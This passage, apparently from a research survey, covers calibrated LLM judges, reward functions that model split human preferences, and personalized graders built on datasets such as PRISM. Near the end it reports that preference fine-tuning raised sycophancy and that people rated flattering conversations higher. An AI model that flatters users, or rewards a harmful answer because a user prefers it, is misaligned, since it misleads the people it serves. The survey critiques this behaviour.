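1 − (*p* − *p*\*)² − *p*\*(1 − *p*\*)

The last term doesn't depend on the judge, so the best strategy is to report *p*\*. Varying the probability for the same pair across attempts lowers the average reward, so the ideal judge also gives the same answer each time. The judge has no access to *p*\*, but it can learn what such pairs have in common from thousands of single votes.

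The researchers proved a similar result for a logarithmic reward, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A judge that gives 99% confidence to a wrong answer loses 0.98 under the Brier reward but 4.6 under the logarithmic one. The Brier reward worked better for both models they trained, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and the researchers suspect that the logarithmic penalties made training unstable.

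The table shows results on 1,000 new pairs, each with ten Gemini votes. Squared error compares the judge's probability with the share of those votes.

| Method | Gemma, squared error | Gemma, matches majority | Qwen, squared error | Qwen, matches majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a probability after reasoning | 0.107 | 78.9% | 0.157 | 72.4% |
| Rescale the untrained judge's confidence | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.117 | 74.0% |
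| Imitation, ten votes per pair | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.114 | 82.6% |
| Brier reward, one vote per pair | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.089 | 85.8% |

The Brier reward gave the best results on both measures, but its error of 0.076 is still large. The square root is 0.28, so the judge typically missed the vote share by about 28 percentage points. Noise in the ten votes can explain only a small part of this error, because removing it would leave a typical error of about 23 points even if every pair were evenly split.

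Temperature scaling, which divides the judge's raw scores by one number chosen on separate data, also did surprisingly well on Gemma. It cut the squared error from 0.116 to 0.084, most of the way to the trained judge's 0.076. It can't correct a wrong verdict, so reinforcement learning's main advantage was in picking the winner.

Li and colleagues also report that training reduced "expected calibration error" by 4–45%, but this is weak evidence of how well the judges predict splits of opinion. They calculated the error after reducing each set of ten votes to a single winner and dropping the ties. Suppose a judge correctly predicts, for each of a thousand pairs, that 60% of the votes will go to one response. That response is the recorded winner every time, so by this measure the judge's confidence is 40 points too low, and a judge that predicted 100% would get a perfect score.

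In a few chosen examples, the judges also predicted split votes poorly. In one, a user asked how to get rid of a rash on the neck. One answer listed creams and home remedies, and the other said only to see an allergist for testing. Gemini's votes split 5–5. The Qwen judge gave the allergist answer 15% before training. After training to predict this kind of split, it gave that answer 90% with imitation, 75% with the Brier reward and 0% with the logarithmic reward.

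The researchers credit the variety of prompts for the success of single votes. To check this, they trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 pairs that had ten votes each, and it did worse than with 50,000 single votes. This suggests that developers can train a judge to predict shares without paying for many votes on each pair.

Training also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the answers. Qwen's verdict stayed the same in 90% of cases when the answers were swapped, compared with 64% for the untrained model when it reasoned before judging. The training data included every pair in both orders, which probably helped.

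Tests against real people were more limited. On PandaLM, where three people labeled each item, the Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward matched the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. The two nearly tied at 0.62 on F1, a measure that gives equal weight to wins, losses and ties. In another test, visitors to Chatbot Arena preferred Gemma 1.0 to Gemma 1.1 in 43.4% of 900 comparisons, and the closest trained judge predicted about 37%. Neither test measures whether a judge can tell which pairs will divide people, because one uses majority labels and the other averages over all pairs.

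### Simulated raters and real ones

The judges learned to predict how Gemini's characters would vote, which is useful only if those characters disagree about the same answers that people do. The characters may well be too similar to one another, because most were told to consider helpfulness and accuracy plus one extra concern, and the same model wrote every verdict.

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, tested whether language models are uncertain about the same texts as people. They used 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, a dataset in which three to five people labeled each comment with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". One person might label a sarcastic comment as amused and another might label it as annoyed. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B each labeled every comment 40 times, ten at each of four temperatures.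 The researchers then compared the entropy of the models' labels with that of the people's labels.

The correlation was only 0.20–0.24 for all four models. RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on GoEmotions, reached 0.47. With so few human labels per comment, even a perfect model would score well below 1, but the comparison between models is still valid. RoBERTa may have an unfair advantage if some of the 2,000 comments were in its training data.

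Raising GPT-5.4-mini's temperature from zero to one barely changed its correlation, which went from 0.22 to 0.21. At zero, repeated samples are nearly identical, so most of its entropy must have come from naming several emotions in one response. Repeated sampling adds randomness, whereas people disagree because they read the comment differently. Inoshita and colleagues make the same distinction and treat their samples only as an estimate of each model's own uncertainty.

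The models did best on emotions that people express with obvious words. The correlation between the models' rates and people's was 0.63–0.76 for gratitude, where comments often contain "thank", and 0.10–0.15 for approval, which depends more on context. This is discouraging for judgements of taste, because a metaphor rarely contains a word that shows who will dislike it.

The researchers also tried to correct the models' label rates afterward. Their best method, isotonic regression, fits a curve for each emotion that never slopes downward and converts the model's rate into the rate expected from people. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the models' labels and people's, where 0 means the two are identical.

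| Model | Before correction | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.471 |
| RoBERTa, trained on human labels | 0.299 | not tested |

The correction reduced the divergence by 12–14% for three models and slightly increased it for Qwen. None of the four came close to RoBERTa's divergence. No curve of this kind can separate two comments that a model gives the same label rates, even if people disagree about only one of them.

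Qwen's low starting figure is also misleading, because the model chose "neutral" 16 percentage points more often than people did. This avoided large errors but didn't show which comments were ambiguous.

None of this directly tests Gemini's characters, since the emotion study used different models and gave them no roles to play. But it is a good reason to collect ten human votes on each of a few hundred of Li and colleagues' pairs before relying on a judge trained on simulated votes.

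### Several reward functions that vote

A judge that estimates a separate percentage for each pair can produce inconsistent estimates. For example, it might estimate that 90% of people prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, and 90% prefer C to A. No group of people with consistent rankings could produce these percentages, because each person can hold at most two of those three preferences.

Halpern and colleagues avoid this by training several reward functions, each with a weight. Every function ranks all the answers, and the forecast for a pair is the total weight of the functions that score the first answer higher. For a prompt *x* and answers *y*₁ and *y*₂, this is

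*p̂*(*x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) = Σⱼ αⱼ · 1[*r*ⱼ(*x*, *y*₁) > *r*ⱼ(*x*, *y*₂)]

Here αⱼ is the weight of reward function *r*ⱼ, the weights add up to 1, and the bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. If *p*\* is the share of people who prefer *y*₁, the set of functions is ε-pairwise calibrated when

E[(*p̂* − *p*\*)²] ≤ ε

where E is the average over prompts and pairs of answers drawn from a starting model. The definition uses only vote shares, so the developer doesn't need to know who cast which vote.

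The five readers from the made-up example show how this works. One reward function, with a weight of 0.6, could rank the metaphors river, weaver, landlord, slow leak. Another, with a weight of 0.4, could rank them in the opposite order. Together they give a 60:40 split on all six pairs, which is how Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eve would vote. But the functions don't recover each reader's preferences, since neither matches Chloe, who likes the weaver best, or Eve, who likes it least.

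Halpern and colleagues proved that about 1/(4ε) reward functions are enough to match the split of preferences in a population of any size, with an average squared error of at most ε. If we draw *k* people at random and give each one a reward function that reproduces their preferences, the share of the sample that prefers *y*₁ in any pair has a variance of *p*\*(1 − *p*\*)/*k*, where *p*\* is the share of the whole population that prefers *y*₁. This variance is never more than 1/(4*k*). The average squared error over all possible samples is therefore at most 1/(4*k*), so at least one sample must have an error no larger than that. Eight functions can achieve a squared error of 0.031, or typically about 18 percentage points, and 25 can achieve 0.01, or about 10 points.

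The theorem shows that a small set exists but not how to find it, because nobody can observe people's complete preferences. The researchers also proved that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for a single prompt when every vote share is known, so there is probably no efficient method that always works.

They therefore built the set one function at a time, starting each from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. They trained the first function to match the vote shares, then trained the next to predict the first one's errors. After adding each function, they recalculated all the weights.

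They tested sets of up to eight functions on four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries, and PersonalLLM, whose "votes" come from other reward models. They compared the results with the lowest error possible for a single function that always gives full weight to the majority's choice. Two to four functions were enough to get below that error, and the gains tapered off at around six.

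This is a weak baseline, because it treats a 60:40 split as 100:0, whereas a conventional reward model can output 60% through the Bradley-Terry formula. A grader that always output 50% would have a lower squared error than the baseline whenever the average majority is below 75%. The average majority was 63% on MultiPref and 74% on HelpSteer2, so such a grader would beat the baseline easily on MultiPref and narrowly on HelpSteer2. The experiment shows that combining several all-or-nothing votes is better than using one, but it does not show that using several functions is better than using one that estimates the probability well.

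The researchers also had each function rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, and the rankings differed substantially. Functions must rank answers differently to represent different tastes, but functions trained on one another's errors could also do so because they had learned different noise. The researchers did not check whether any of the functions resembled a real person's preferences.

One practical advantage of a set of functions over a percentage is that a developer can train a separate language model on each function and choose among the models at random, in proportion to the weights. If two functions have weights of 60% and 40%, their models will receive those shares of requests, even if training makes each model give the answer its function scores highest almost every time. The developer could also show users an answer from each model, or let them choose a model. However, this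 approach requires training and storing several models instead of one.

Some sets could include a function that reflects extreme views. Halpern and colleagues proved that developers can remove outliers without losing much calibration, but the guarantee is weak on contested data. On MultiPref, even the best single function would contradict about 37% of votes, and a function is an outlier under the theorem only if it contradicts more than twice that share.

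### Using and checking a forecast

Correctly forecasting that 60% of people prefer one answer doesn't settle which answer a developer should give. In the Pell Grant example, a perfect forecast would still show that most users prefer the advice that leaves out the grant. Halpern and colleagues add that on highly sensitive questions, a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than any mix of answers that matches the spread of opinion in the population.

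A predicted split in votes, like the votes themselves, can't separate differences in taste from error or indifference. Indifference is a particular problem for sets of reward functions because each function counts fully toward one answer, so a population that slightly prefers A will look like two groups with opposite tastes.

Matching the split of opinion on every pair doesn't guarantee the right shares when people choose among more than two answers either. In the two-function example, the function with 60% of the weight ranks the river first, and the one with 40% ranks the slow leak first. Among the five readers, only two put the river first, while two chose the slow leak and Chloe chose the weaver. To detect this mismatch, researchers would have to ask people to rank several answers or pick a favorite from a longer list.

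Every forecast also depends on whose votes it predicts. Li and colleagues gave their everyday user four times the weight of a creative critic, but a literary magazine might do the reverse. The same judge could then be badly wrong about how the magazine's readers would vote on the same answers.

Checking the forecasts can require more votes than training the grader. With ten votes, a measured share of 60% has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, and with 100 votes, about 10. This noise also inflates the measured error. On pairs that split 60:40, a perfect forecast compared with four votes per pair would have an average squared error of 0.06. Halpern and colleagues proved that this extra error is the same for every set of functions tested on the same kind of data, so researchers can still tell which set is best.

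Researchers can test calibration more cheaply by collecting one vote per pair. They could take 1,000 pairs for which the grader predicts that 60% of readers will prefer one response, and check whether about 600 votes go to the predicted favorite, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. A grader could pass this test by predicting 60% for every pair in an equal mixture of pairs that split 90:10 and 30:70, so researchers should also compare its Brier score with another grader's on the same votes. Even if a grader did well on both checks, its predictions would not show which readers prefer the other response.

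## Graders fitted to one person

A grader can learn that Ana prefers the river and Dev the slow leak only if the ratings show who gave them. Most preference datasets leave this out. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. It links 68,371 scored answers to 1,500 participants from 75 countries and includes each person's demographics, values and wishes for how an AI should behave.

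Participants each held about five conversations on topics of their choice. In each one, they wrote an opening prompt, received answers from up to four of 21 language models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at every later turn.

With this data, researchers can fit a grader to some of a person's ratings and test it on the rest, for example by correlating its scores with that person's own. But they can't compare two people's ratings of the same conversation, because participants wrote their own prompts and each conversation developed differently. The closest available comparison is between people whose opening prompts were almost identical, such as seven religious and seven irreligious participants who all asked whether God exists. Even these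 people mostly rated different answers. If the interface drew four models at random from 21, two people asking the same question would have fewer than one model in common on average.

Differences between people's ratings are harder to interpret when they ask about different topics. If Dev's ratings average 20 points below Ana's, he may be a harsher rater, or he may have asked about abortion and received refusals while she asked for recipes.

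### Correcting for how people use the scale

Some people rarely give a score above 70, and others rarely go below it. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a workshop paper at ICML 2026, corrects for this without retraining the reward model. Each person gets their own straight line from reward to rating:

rating = slope × reward + offset

The offset is the rating they give an answer with a reward of zero, and the slope is how much their rating rises with each point of reward. A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so the method pulls each person's slope and offset toward the population's. The weight on the person's own estimate is

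τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² measures how much people really differ and V is the uncertainty in this person's estimate.

Suppose a new rater, Fay, scores three answers.

| Reward | Rating predicted for an average person | Fay's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 50 |
| 0 | 60 | 45 |
| −1 | 50 | 25 |

The population's line has an offset of 60 and a slope of 10. The line that best fits Fay's ratings has an offset of 40 and a slope of 12.5. Suppose that people's offsets have a variance of 100, their slopes have a variance of 50, and the noise in a single rating has a variance of 300. With three ratings, V for the offset is 300 / 3 = 100, so the weight on Fay's own offset is 0.5 and her estimated offset is 50, halfway between hers and the population's. V for the slope is 300 / (1² + 0² + 1²) = 150, so the weight on her own slope is 0.25 and her estimated slope is about 10.6. With twelve ratings, the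 weight on her own offset would rise to 0.8.

If the reward model then gives the river 2.0 and the weaver 0, the corrected predictions for Fay are 71 and 50, instead of 80 and 60. The river still ranks first, because rescaling with a positive slope can't change which of two answers a person is predicted to prefer. A negative slope would reverse that person's entire predicted ranking, but only one of Raj's 1,394 PRISM raters had one.

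On PRISM, the correction lowered the typical error in predicting a person's ratings from 25.5 points to 23.3, a reduction of 8.58%. Correcting offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and Raj found this part of the gain even with shuffled rewards, which contain no information about the answers. So most of the improvement comes from knowing how generously a person rates rather than which answers they prefer. The correction did not change how often the grader picked the preferred answer, which stayed at 68.34% of pairs.

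The correction can still help when developers average ratings from people who rated different answers. A harsh rater lowers the averages of the answers they saw, and an offset can fix this. But the method needs about five ratings per person. With around three, it did worse than the population's line, so it would be too early to correct Fay's scores. The method also made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. When Raj predicted each person's later ratings from only their earlier ones, the error fell by 7.55%, so the offsets seem fairly stable, at least over the short period in which PRISM collected its data.

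### Letting the reward depend on the person

To predict that Dev and Ana will choose different metaphors, a grader has to give the same answer different rewards for different people. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, do this with a user vector *z*, a list of numbers that summarizes a person's taste. One part of their model, the encoder, works out *z* from a few pairs the person has already judged. The other part scores an answer given *z*, so the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

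P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A, z) − r(B, z))))

If Dev has chosen the landlord over the weaver, the encoder can give him a vector that makes the slow leak score higher than the river, while Ana's vector reverses that order. A few choices leave some doubt, so the encoder produces a range of plausible vectors rather than a single one. The training loss penalizes ranges that stray far from a standard one, which helps keep the encoder from inferring too much from a few choices.

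*PAL* (2024) describes each person's preferences as a mixture of a few shared prototypes. For a new person, developers keep the prototypes and learn only how much weight to give each one, which takes a few comparisons. In simulations, however, learning several prototypes could reduce accuracy when the training data contained too few ratings per person.

Poddar and colleagues reported large gains over an ordinary reward model, but they used constructed users. In one test, one "user" always chose the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one, and the researchers removed the pairs on which the two agreed. Their method, built on GPT-2, reached 74.8% accuracy, compared with 49.8% for the ordinary model. When two equally common users disagree about every pair, a grader that can't tell them apart will be right half the time at best. With four such users, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%.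 The test shows that the method can separate opposite tastes, but real people's tastes are rarely so clearly opposed.

The encoder can also fail to learn anything about individual users. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows cases in which users with different preferences received indistinguishable vectors. The reward model then predicts an average across users. The penalty on the vectors encourages this, because the easiest way to avoid it is to give every user the same range.

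Another successor, *P-GenRM* (2026), writes an evaluation for the particular user before giving a score. This is slower than scoring directly, but Raj reports that it predicted PRISM ratings more accurately than his own correction did.

### Results with real people

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these methods on 131 users of Chatbot Arena and 723 PRISM participants, and introduces a new one. In the new method, a language model generates a possible explanation for each of a person's past choices and keeps only the explanations that led it to predict the choice correctly. It then writes a short persona from these explanations and adds the past choices that best help it predict the person's other choices. The table shows accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B.

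| Grader | Information about the person | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | None | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| Judge | Demographics | – | 54.1% |
| Judge | Persona and past choices | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| Variational preference learning | User vector | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL | Weights on prototypes | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Conventional reward model | None | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Conventional reward model | Persona and past choices | 69.7% | 62.7% |

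A conventional reward model given no information about the person beat both methods with learned user representations. It had the advantage of training on the full datasets, while the personalized methods used a filtered subset. But conditions were closer to equal in the last two rows, and there the personal information made no clear difference. The margins of error were about 5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2 on PRISM.

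The judges scored low partly because Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five language-model judges tended to disagree, which pushes any similar judge toward 50%. On a newer, similarly named benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best frontier model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in every domain, and larger models weren't reliably better.

People have also judged personalized models directly. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 PRISM participants returned after two years, and each talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. The second was a version trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM preferences. The third also had ten learned "soft tokens" for each person, which work like a user vector placed in front of the prompt. The fourth was a Llama model whose prompt described the participant.

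| Model | Chosen as best first answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with ordinary Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled preferences, with personal tokens | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | 0 |
| Llama with a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The experiment tested chatbots rather than graders, but it shows how much individual data can add. Training on pooled preferences gave most of the benefit, and personal tokens added only about 1.5 points out of 100. When participants ranked the models after full conversations, the difference between the models with and without personal tokens was too small to distinguish from chance.

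Kirk, Liu and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already be partly personalized. If people who like blunt answers tend to ask different questions from people who like gentle ones, a model can learn which style suits which question without any information about who is asking. This wouldn't help with Ana and Dev, because they both asked for a metaphor about time.

### Imitating a particular evaluator

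A judge can also learn about a person from examples in its prompt, without any training. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PERSONAJUDGE* with 32 trained annotators, who made 4,200 judgements about pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each task had 21 annotators, who each judged 100 pairs as "prefer A", "neutral" or "prefer B". Afterwards, the annotators watched replays of their sessions and explained their reasoning aloud. The researchers also recorded how the annotators used the interface, such as what they opened and in what order.

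For each annotator, the researchers set aside 40 pairs as possible examples and tested on the other 60. They gave the judge up to eight examples per question. The judge first predicted whether the person would have a preference and, if so, then predicted which answer they would choose. Four models served as judges, all from 2024 or early 2025.

| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
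| Random guess | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Judge without examples, average | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judge with the person's examples, average | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet without examples | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and reasoning | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The best setup gained 9.9 points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness, but the average gains were 2.8 and 1.4. The researchers used the same test pairs to pick that setup from 64 combinations and to measure its gains, so its real advantage is probably somewhat smaller.

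Some of the gain came from learning about the person. When He and colleagues swapped in examples from other annotators, accuracy fell by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. The spoken explanations helped most. Records of how people used the interface often made the predictions worse, perhaps because a long pause can be a sign of careful thought or just a break.

However, the judge didn't clearly beat the much simpler method of always predicting each person's most common answer. The simple method was slightly ahead on harmlessness, and the judge led by 4.2 points on helpfulness, a gap that could be due to chance. An annotator who nearly always answers "neutral" is easy to predict without knowing their taste.

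He and colleagues point to the 20–23% of judgements in which an annotator departed from the consensus. A grader that always predicts the consensus gets all of these wrong, while theirs got about 36% right. Random guessing among three options would get 33%, so this is weak evidence that the judge understood people's unusual opinions. (An ordinary judge that leaned toward the consensus might do worse than random, though.)

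### Describing a person instead

Developers often have none of a person's past choices to learn from, so they give the judge a description of the person, such as "a 34-year-old woman who works part-time". This seems to help very little. In Ryan and colleagues' tests on PRISM, adding demographics raised a 3B judge's accuracy from 51.7% to 55.0% but lowered a 70B judge's from 54.4% to 53.9%. A few of the person's past choices raised the 70B judge's accuracy to 57.8%.

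Demographics may contain too little information about taste. Raj checked whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English explained the differences between people's slopes and offsets. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. Slopes and offsets describe how people use the rating scale rather than what they prefer, but the result gives little reason to expect that demographics can predict a person's ratings.

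Even with a detailed description of a person, a language model may not reliably predict which conversation they will prefer. Kirk, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o play the role of each returning participant, using their demographics, their stated values and their own account of how an AI should behave. After reading the participant's four conversations, GPT-4o picked their favorite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It also favored whichever conversation came first, ranking the first one top in 33.8% of cases and the last one top in 15.0%.

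GPT-4o usually got an individual's favorite wrong when it simulated their rankings, but the overall strengths of the four models estimated from the simulated rankings correlated at 0.99 with those estimated from real ones. A developer who checked only the overall result would miss these errors and conclude that GPT-4o could replace the participants.

The model with a description in its prompt did poorly partly because its answers were shorter, and participants preferred longer ones. Its first answers averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for ordinary Llama and 355 for the two fine-tuned versions. After the researchers adjusted for length, the disadvantage in people's choices and rankings was no longer clear. They also used fairly small models and didn't optimize the prompts, so a frontier model might make better use of a description.

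### How much individual fit is possible

Existing methods get most of their benefit from a few ratings. PersonaJudge stopped improving after four examples. SynthesizeMe beat an unpersonalized judge with five past choices, and its accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points with each further choice up to 15, the most that Ryan and colleagues tested. Choosing the comparisons that would reveal most about the user could reduce the number needed. Poddar and colleagues did this in simulated robot tasks and got the same performance from half as many comparisons.

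None of this shows what a grader could learn from hundreds of conversations with one person. Ryan and colleagues note that no such dataset is available to academic researchers. The companies that run chatbots may well have one.

People's inconsistency sets another limit. Since participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their verdicts only 68% of the time, it might seem that no grader could do better, but a grader doesn't have to reproduce a person's random lapses. Suppose someone picks their favorite of two answers with probability *p* each time. Two independent choices match with probability

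p² + (1 − p)²

which is 68% when *p* is 80%. A grader that always predicted the favorite would then be right 80% of the time. If the person instead had firm views on some pairs and flipped a coin on the others, the best possible accuracy would be 68%. The true limit for people this consistent lies somewhere between the two, assuming that they choose between two options and don't remember their earlier choices.

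The same reasoning applies to the ceiling that Kirk, Liu and colleagues use for GPT-4o. The ceiling is 68.8%, which is how often participants' ratings and rankings of the same four conversations agreed on a favorite. A very good grader could in principle exceed it. But participants gave both judgements in one sitting, so they would probably have been less consistent a week later. In the study by He and colleagues, annotators didn't repeat any judgements after a delay, so nobody knows how close 58% is to the limit there.

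It's also unclear how well a personal grader transfers to new topics. In the PRISM-X experiment, the fine-tuned models kept their advantage when participants discussed their emotional wellbeing, which was not one of the original conversation types. But most of that advantage came from pooled training. For the ten annotators who did both PersonaJudge tasks, how well the judge predicted someone on helpfulness was only weakly correlated with how well it predicted them on harmlessness (0.18).

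People's broad wishes seem to last. After two years, 92% of returning participants agreed that their original description of how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences. But a description like "be honest and concise" can stay accurate for years and still be too general to predict which metaphor someone would choose.

### Objections to personal graders

A grader trained on one person's preferences may learn to reward flattery. In the PRISM-X experiment, fine-tuning raised sycophancy by half a point on a ten-point scale, and participants rated more sycophantic conversations higher, even after an adjustment for length. The comparison combined the personal and pooled models, so it doesn't show whether personal data made the problem worse. It might, because when someone rewards agreement, a personal model has no other people's ratings to dilute theirs. Developers could score flattery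 separately and subtract it from the grader's score, or ask people to rate advice after they have acted on it. Either seems better than relying on ratings people give while they are enjoying the flattery.

Personalization could also narrow what people see. If Ana's grader always picks the river answer, she may never find out that she would have liked the landlord answer, and she will never give the rating that would correct the grader. Ryan and colleagues cite research on recommender systems that raises similar concerns about amplifying extreme views. But a pooled grader can give everybody the river answer, while personal graders would at least give different people different answers. Occasionally showing an answer that the grader ranks lower would help with both problems, though users would like some of those answers less.

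Fitting a grader to someone requires a record of their choices, which can reveal their politics, religion or health. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues replaced names with pseudonymous IDs and checked for identifying details, but acknowledge that privacy risks remain. People object less when they provide the information deliberately. Returning participants rated methods based on explicit ratings or stated preferences 74 out of 100 for acceptability on average, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from data such as chat history, demographics or psychological traits. Explicit choices also seem to predict taste better. In PersonaJudge, the interface records, which were the more intrusive data, mostly made the judge less accurate.

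Group labels risk stereotyping. A judge that knows only someone's age and religion can do little more than guess what such people usually like. Demographics improve predictions so little that the gain in accuracy does little to offset the insult. Pulling estimates of people's preferences toward a population average is less offensive but has a similar drawback. Raj points out that the estimates for people with few ratings move furthest toward the average, so if an underrepresented group contributes fewer ratings, the method will erase more of what is distinctive about its members. He recommends checking the results for minority raters separately.

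A user's preferences shouldn't decide every question. If a user prefers to hear that a dangerous dose of a medicine is safe, a grader that predicts this preference perfectly will reward a harmful answer. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues ask whether some preferences should not count as legitimate feedback, for example because they conflict with the person's own interests or other people's. A sensible approach is to check correctness and safety against a shared standard, then use the personal grader to choose among the answers that pass. Ryan and colleagues similarly recommend strictly enforcing ethical guidelines alongside the personal reward model.

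A shared standard works well for judging medicine doses, and a grader fitted to one person works well for judging metaphors, but many questions fall between these cases. For example, annotators disagree about when a chatbot should refuse, and somebody has to decide which side becomes the shared standard. Graders fitted to individuals could inform that decision by showing whose judgements the standard overrides.
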